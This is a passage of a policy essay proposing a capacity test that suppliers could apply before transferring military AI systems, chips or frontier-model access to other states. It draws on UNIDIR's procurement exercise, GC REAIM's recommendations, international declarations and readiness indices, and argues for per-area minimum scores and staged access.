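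Even rich exporters might not score well. Goussac and Boulanin struggled to establish how states that are speeding up procurement apply their responsible AI commitments. Britain's 2024 procurement model limits digital programmes to three years but does not explicitly include those commitments in the process. Existing methods for testing machine-learning systems are expensive and far from comprehensive, so a high score would mean that a state tests as well as anyone currently can.

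### UNIDIR's procurement exercise

In 2025, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran an exercise that shows which safeguards officials would choose when short of time. As Afina describes in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, government delegates and some outside experts at five regional meetings played officials in an escalating conflict. They had two months to buy an electronic warfare system, a swarm of uncrewed surveillance craft, and software to help commanders make decisions, including decisions to use force. For each purchase, they chose three of ten safeguards.

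These are the shares of each region's votes for six of the safeguards on the decision-support software:

| Safeguard | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 17.1% | 17.9% | 16.1% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Regular audits by an independent third party | 2.3% | 1.1% | 16.1% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
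| Full access to training data and test records | 17.1% | 14.7% | 3.2% | 14.8% | 13.2% |
| Digital forensics | 7.0% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| Buyer takes over all maintenance | 14.7% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Supplier keeps a backdoor to monitor for vulnerabilities | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |

Each participant had three votes, so a safeguard that everyone chose would have received 33.3 per cent of the total, and a share of about 17 per cent means that roughly half the participants chose it. The regions agreed on legal reviews for this software, which received about that share in each. For the electronic warfare system, legal reviews received 3 per cent in West Asia and the Middle East, compared with 23.3 per cent in Europe and North America.

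Roughly half the European and North American participants wanted outside audits of the decision-support software, but only about one in thirty at the Asia-Pacific meeting did. Afina's summary describes support for third-party review as low in every region, which does not match the European and North American votes on this software or on electronic warfare. Hesitant participants worried about confidentiality and suggested vetting the auditors, or giving the job to a parliamentary body or another part of the government.

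The numbers are only a rough guide. Judging by the smallest shares, probably about ten people voted at the European and North American meeting, and the region's published shares for the decision-support software add up to only about 93 per cent. UNIDIR treats the results as indications of what participants thought, not as regional positions.

The exercise presented the backdoor as a way to find vulnerabilities, but a supplier could also use it to monitor how the buyer used a weapon after delivery. Almost no participants voted for it. More supported digital forensics, which would let investigators reconstruct an incident afterwards. A supplier would probably have more success asking a buyer to keep logs and open them after a serious incident than asking to monitor its operations permanently.

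Many participants wanted to take over all maintenance, including retraining the model, although most of them said their countries lacked the people and skills to do it. An assessor should therefore check who will retrain the system after the sale. If the buyer insists on retraining it without qualified staff, the system may become less reliable with each update.

### Operators, commanders and records

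In 2023 the Dutch foreign ministry set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which brought together specialists in law, computing and military affairs. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) recommends in detail what armed forces should do once they have a system.

Operators need training in when the system is likely to fail as well as in how to use it. People tend to trust a computer's answer, especially under time pressure, which is known as automation bias. An assessor could watch an exercise in which the software recommends several false targets and count how many the operators reject. If operators have ten seconds to decide on each target, their review may do little to catch errors, even if they are well trained.

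Commanders have legal duties that a machine cannot take over. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is accountable for violations by people under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. GC REAIM warns against extending this doctrine to treat an AI system like a subordinate soldier. The assessor should be able to tell from the army's procedures who approved the system for use, who can suspend it, and who decides on each attack.

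Investigators can establish what happened only if the army keeps the right records. The commission recommends logging the points at which people intervened, the model's settings, its training and validation data, software patches, and its outputs. Inspectors could also use the patch log to identify software changes, which they cannot see from a serial number.

Participants in UNIDIR's exercise then considered what a government should do after an AI system contributes to an unintended result. They wanted it to suspend the system immediately, have a designated unit trace both the malfunction and the human decisions involved, and inform the public and any affected states. Afina reports particular concern that buyers in the Global South may have no effective legal remedy against a foreign supplier unless their contract settles who is liable. The recipient's capacity also depends partly on the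 supplier, because an army cannot investigate a failure properly if the manufacturer refuses to explain how it trained the model.

### What declarations on military AI say about transfers

Since 2019, governments and international bodies have published many sets of principles for military AI. The SIPRI study compares nine of them and finds that most call for reliability, traceability and human responsibility. The principles are a good source of headings for a test, but they contain few measurable standards and very little about transfers.

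The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) calls on endorsing states to adopt measures for developing and using their own military AI, such as legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, rigorous testing, training, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It does not make sales to other countries conditional on the buyer adopting the same measures.

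The *Blueprint for Action* (2024) from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) comes closer to the subject. Paragraph 6 stresses the need for "robust control and security measures" to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring and misusing potentially harmful military AI. It adds that these measures should not undermine fair access to the benefits of AI outside the military domain. The paragraph does not define an irresponsible actor or call for suppliers to assess buyers. A government could cite the paragraph when refusing to sell a targeting system to an army with no legal reviewers, but it could also approve the sale without breaking any commitment in the text.

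The next summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its principles cover human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. States also agreed to share information on their national oversight arrangements where consistent with national security. This would help a supplier assess a buyer, though a government could cite national security to withhold any of it. For states that lack expertise, paragraph 6 of REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) emphasises capacity-building through cooperation and knowledge-sharing.

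Support for these texts has fallen. According to GC REAIM, 58 states endorsed the 2023 summit's document and 63 endorsed the 2024 one. Dawn reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit signed at first. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45, including Turkey, Pakistan and Ukraine but not the United States, China, Saudi Arabia or the UAE. According to a commentary from the Singaporean institute RSIS (2026), the 2026 document also left out three of the Global Commission's five core recommendations. In any case, a supplier should give a signature little weight, as it would any other government promise.

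The commission's report includes two ideas that a supplier could use. It asks companies that make general-purpose AI to find ways to track possible military repurposing, and governments could use these methods in end-use monitoring. It also proposes a "Military Readiness Assessment Methodology", in which states would assess themselves and then review one another to measure progress and direct help where states need it. The commission does not suggest making sales depend on the result.

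### What AI readiness indices measure

A supplier might use a published assessment of AI readiness to judge a civilian recipient, but UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology sets no pass mark. The methodology helps governments prepare to carry out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. It examines a country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure, and produces a national report on strengths and gaps.

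The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, ranks countries. Its 2024 edition scored 188 governments on how ready they were to use AI in public services, using 40 indicators covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Countries gained points for having, for example, a national AI strategy, good broadband and successful technology companies.

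These measures are useful to a government planning its investments, but a country could do well on them without being able to protect a frontier model. Fast broadband makes a stolen file easier to send abroad. A large technology sector gives a state more engineers to hire as inspectors, but also more companies that might want to resell computing power. Both measures also describe whole countries, so they can miss a single badly guarded building from which a model could be stolen.

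Narrower indices come closer to measuring parts of the test. The International Telecommunication Union's Global Cybersecurity Index covers national measures such as cybercrime laws, emergency response teams and training. The Peddling Peril Index, from the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, ranks countries' strategic trade controls on both legislation and enforcement. It is probably the best published starting point for scoring diversion control, but it focuses mainly on the spread of weapons of mass destruction and does not measure whether a country's cloud companies know who is renting their chips.

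An assessor judging use governance would learn more from how a government has handled particular systems. GC REAIM describes Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which officials complete when they procure automated systems outside the military. They consider possible effects on people's rights, health and economic well-being, and on the environment, then assign the system to one of four levels. Higher levels call for stronger safeguards, and the government publishes the results. An assessor could read several of these results and check whether any led to a change.

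A government needs further abilities to supervise a frontier model. Its health ministry, for instance, should be able to test the model's advice in the languages its patients speak. Someone outside the ministry should have the authority to suspend the service and the technical knowledge to recognise when that is necessary. Neither UNESCO's methodology nor the Oxford Insights ranking tests governments for these abilities.

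### Combining the scores

Suppose State A scores 4 for security capacity, 4 for diversion control and 1 for use governance. Its average is (4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 = 3, so it passes a test that requires an average of 3 but fails one that requires at least 2 in every part.

The minimum is the better rule here because strong security does not make up for poor use governance. State A would protect a targeting system from thieves and then give it to untrained operators whose attacks no lawyer reviews. Giving use governance double weight would lower State A's average to (4 + 4 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2.5. But the state could bring the average back to 3 without training any operators, by raising its other two scores to 5.

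The minimums should depend on what the supplier is transferring. State B, a second invented case, scores 2 for security, 3 for diversion control and 4 for use governance, so its average is also 3. With the following minimums, the results would be:

| Transfer | Minimum for security / diversion / use | State A (4 / 4 / 1) | State B (2 / 3 / 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shipment of chips | 3 / 3 / 2 | Fails on use | Fails on security |
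| Limited hosted access | 2 / 2 / 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Targeting system | 3 / 3 / 4 | Fails on use | Fails on security |

An average threshold of 3 would have approved all six transfers. The minimums approve two.

Hosted access can have the lowest requirements because the provider can withdraw it. The provider can also block dangerous requests and report unusual use, doing some of the supervision that the recipient cannot yet do. These safeguards would justify letting State A's tax office use a model to answer letters, but not letting its police use one to choose suspects.

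Chips need stronger security and diversion control, since the supplier cannot recall them. The state's use governance matters too, because the government might take over a commercial data centre for its own purposes. A licence could still allow chips for a well-run private operator in State A if it barred the operator from serving the army and police, and if the assessment scored the operator's use governance instead of the state's. That exception would be safe only if the law protected the operator from being forced to serve them.

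A recipient's mistakes with a targeting system can kill people who had no say in the sale, and the supplier may learn of the mistakes only afterwards. A minimum of 4 for use governance requires the army to have already found and corrected failures in systems it uses. It could have built this record with older weapons or simpler software.

With separate scores, each state can also see what to do next. State B might reach 3 for security within a year by hiring specialists and rebuilding its server rooms. State A would need new laws, trained reviewers and independent investigators, which would take longer. But with minimums, one mistaken score can decide the result. If assessors cannot agree whether State A deserves 1 or 2, they should run another practical check before deciding.

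### A capable state with bad aims

A state could do well on nearly every check and still intend harm. An efficient secret police force would secure its systems, exclude unauthorised users, test its software and keep thorough records of its arrests. Better testing might make repression worse, since police can find more dissidents with an accurate surveillance model than with a faulty one.

The test can detect some of these cases because governing use takes law and effective oversight as well as technical skill. A police force that no court can restrain should score badly, however competent its engineers are. The best evidence of effective oversight would be a case in which a judge, parliament or inspector stopped the government from using a system it wanted to keep.

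Assessors would also have to look beyond the armed forces' wartime procedures. Participants in UNIDIR's meetings pointed out that some countries use their armed forces for policing, sometimes with the same AI technology. Legal reviewers who cleared a drone's recognition software for the battlefield might not have considered its use against a crowd at home.

This only partly answers the objection. Some governments have courts that willingly approve repression, and an army can use a lawful, well-tested weapon in a war of aggression. The supplier therefore has to judge the recipient's intentions separately, as EU governments are supposed to do when they license arms. Passing the capacity test would make a state eligible, but the supplier could still refuse because of the state's conduct. Intentions can also change suddenly after an election or a coup. Where that risk is high, the supplier has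 good reason to offer hosted access instead of chips or weights.

### Access as a way to build capacity

Another objection is that states may need access to AI before they can learn to govern it. Engineers cannot learn to test a model they have never run, and a regulator in a country without large data centres gets no practice inspecting them. A strict test could therefore keep poorer states permanently below the standard.

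Developing countries have raised related concerns. Afina reports that participants in the regional meetings linked unequal access to data, expertise and infrastructure with dependence on foreign technology. They noted that many developing countries lack the resources for some of the proposed procurement safeguards, and they wanted neutral international guidance on procurement that took account of regional conditions, including proxy wars and threats from armed groups. They valued open-source AI for making the technology accessible, particularly in the Global South, but recognised that it could spread to armed groups.

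Some of the necessary capacity does not depend on new imports. An army can set up legal reviews and train investigators using the weapons it already has. It needs access mainly to test AI systems and train operators, and a supplier can provide this in stages:

| Stage | What the recipient gets | What it has to show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hosted access for a few civilian agencies, with the provider keeping logs | It finds and stops misuse by its own staff |
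| 2 | Wider hosted access, or a military system in a simulator | Its testers find faults that the supplier has planted |
| 3 | A small shipment of chips, or a military system for supervised exercises | Its chip records match an inspection, or its operators reject false targets |
| 4 | The full transfer | It passes repeat inspections and reviews major software updates |

The supplier should publish the requirements for each stage and give a reasoned decision by a fixed date. Otherwise stage 1 could become permanent, and the recipient would have little reason to keep improving. The trainers and laboratories also need funding. The 2024 REAIM Blueprint commits participants to more international cooperation on capacity-building but does not set a budget. A supplier that makes capacity a condition of sale has a particular reason to contribute, because its own rule creates the cost.

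A country at war may be unable to wait for four stages. Goussac and Boulanin observe that governments under acute pressure may knowingly accept weaker governance to get AI systems sooner. The supplier could limit the first delivery to a narrower use, such as intercepting incoming drones away from populated areas, while the recipient trains reviewers for systems that select targets on the ground. This still carries some risk, but civilians may also die if the supplier withholds a working air defence.

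### Assessors who favour allies

A formal test would not remove the political preferences that influenced American decisions on India and the UAE, and it might even disguise them as technical findings. For example, an assessor could give an ally's customs service a generous 3 and a rival's a strict 2.

Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each score would make it harder for the supplier government to favor its allies. The government could also separate the assessors from the officials who promote exports, include experts from countries outside its alliances, and let the recipient respond to the findings before they become final. It should score itself on the same scale and publish the results. It could still approve a sale to an ally that failed the assessment, but it would have to call the decision an exception and defend it.

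Peer review, as GC REAIM proposes, would give recipients a say in the assessments, although governments might go easy on one another in the hope of similar treatment. An outside inspectorate would be more independent but harder to establish for military systems. States declined to create an international body for weapons reviews in the 1970s, and most participants outside Europe and North America gave third-party audits a low priority in UNIDIR's exercise. Inspections would be easier to start in civilian data centres, because their operators already hire outside auditors.

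Testing armed forces on invented systems would reduce both the secrecy problem and the opportunity for favouritism. Reviewers in an allied state and a non-aligned one could examine the same fictional targeting system without revealing anything about their real weapons. A panel could then mark their answers without knowing which country wrote them.
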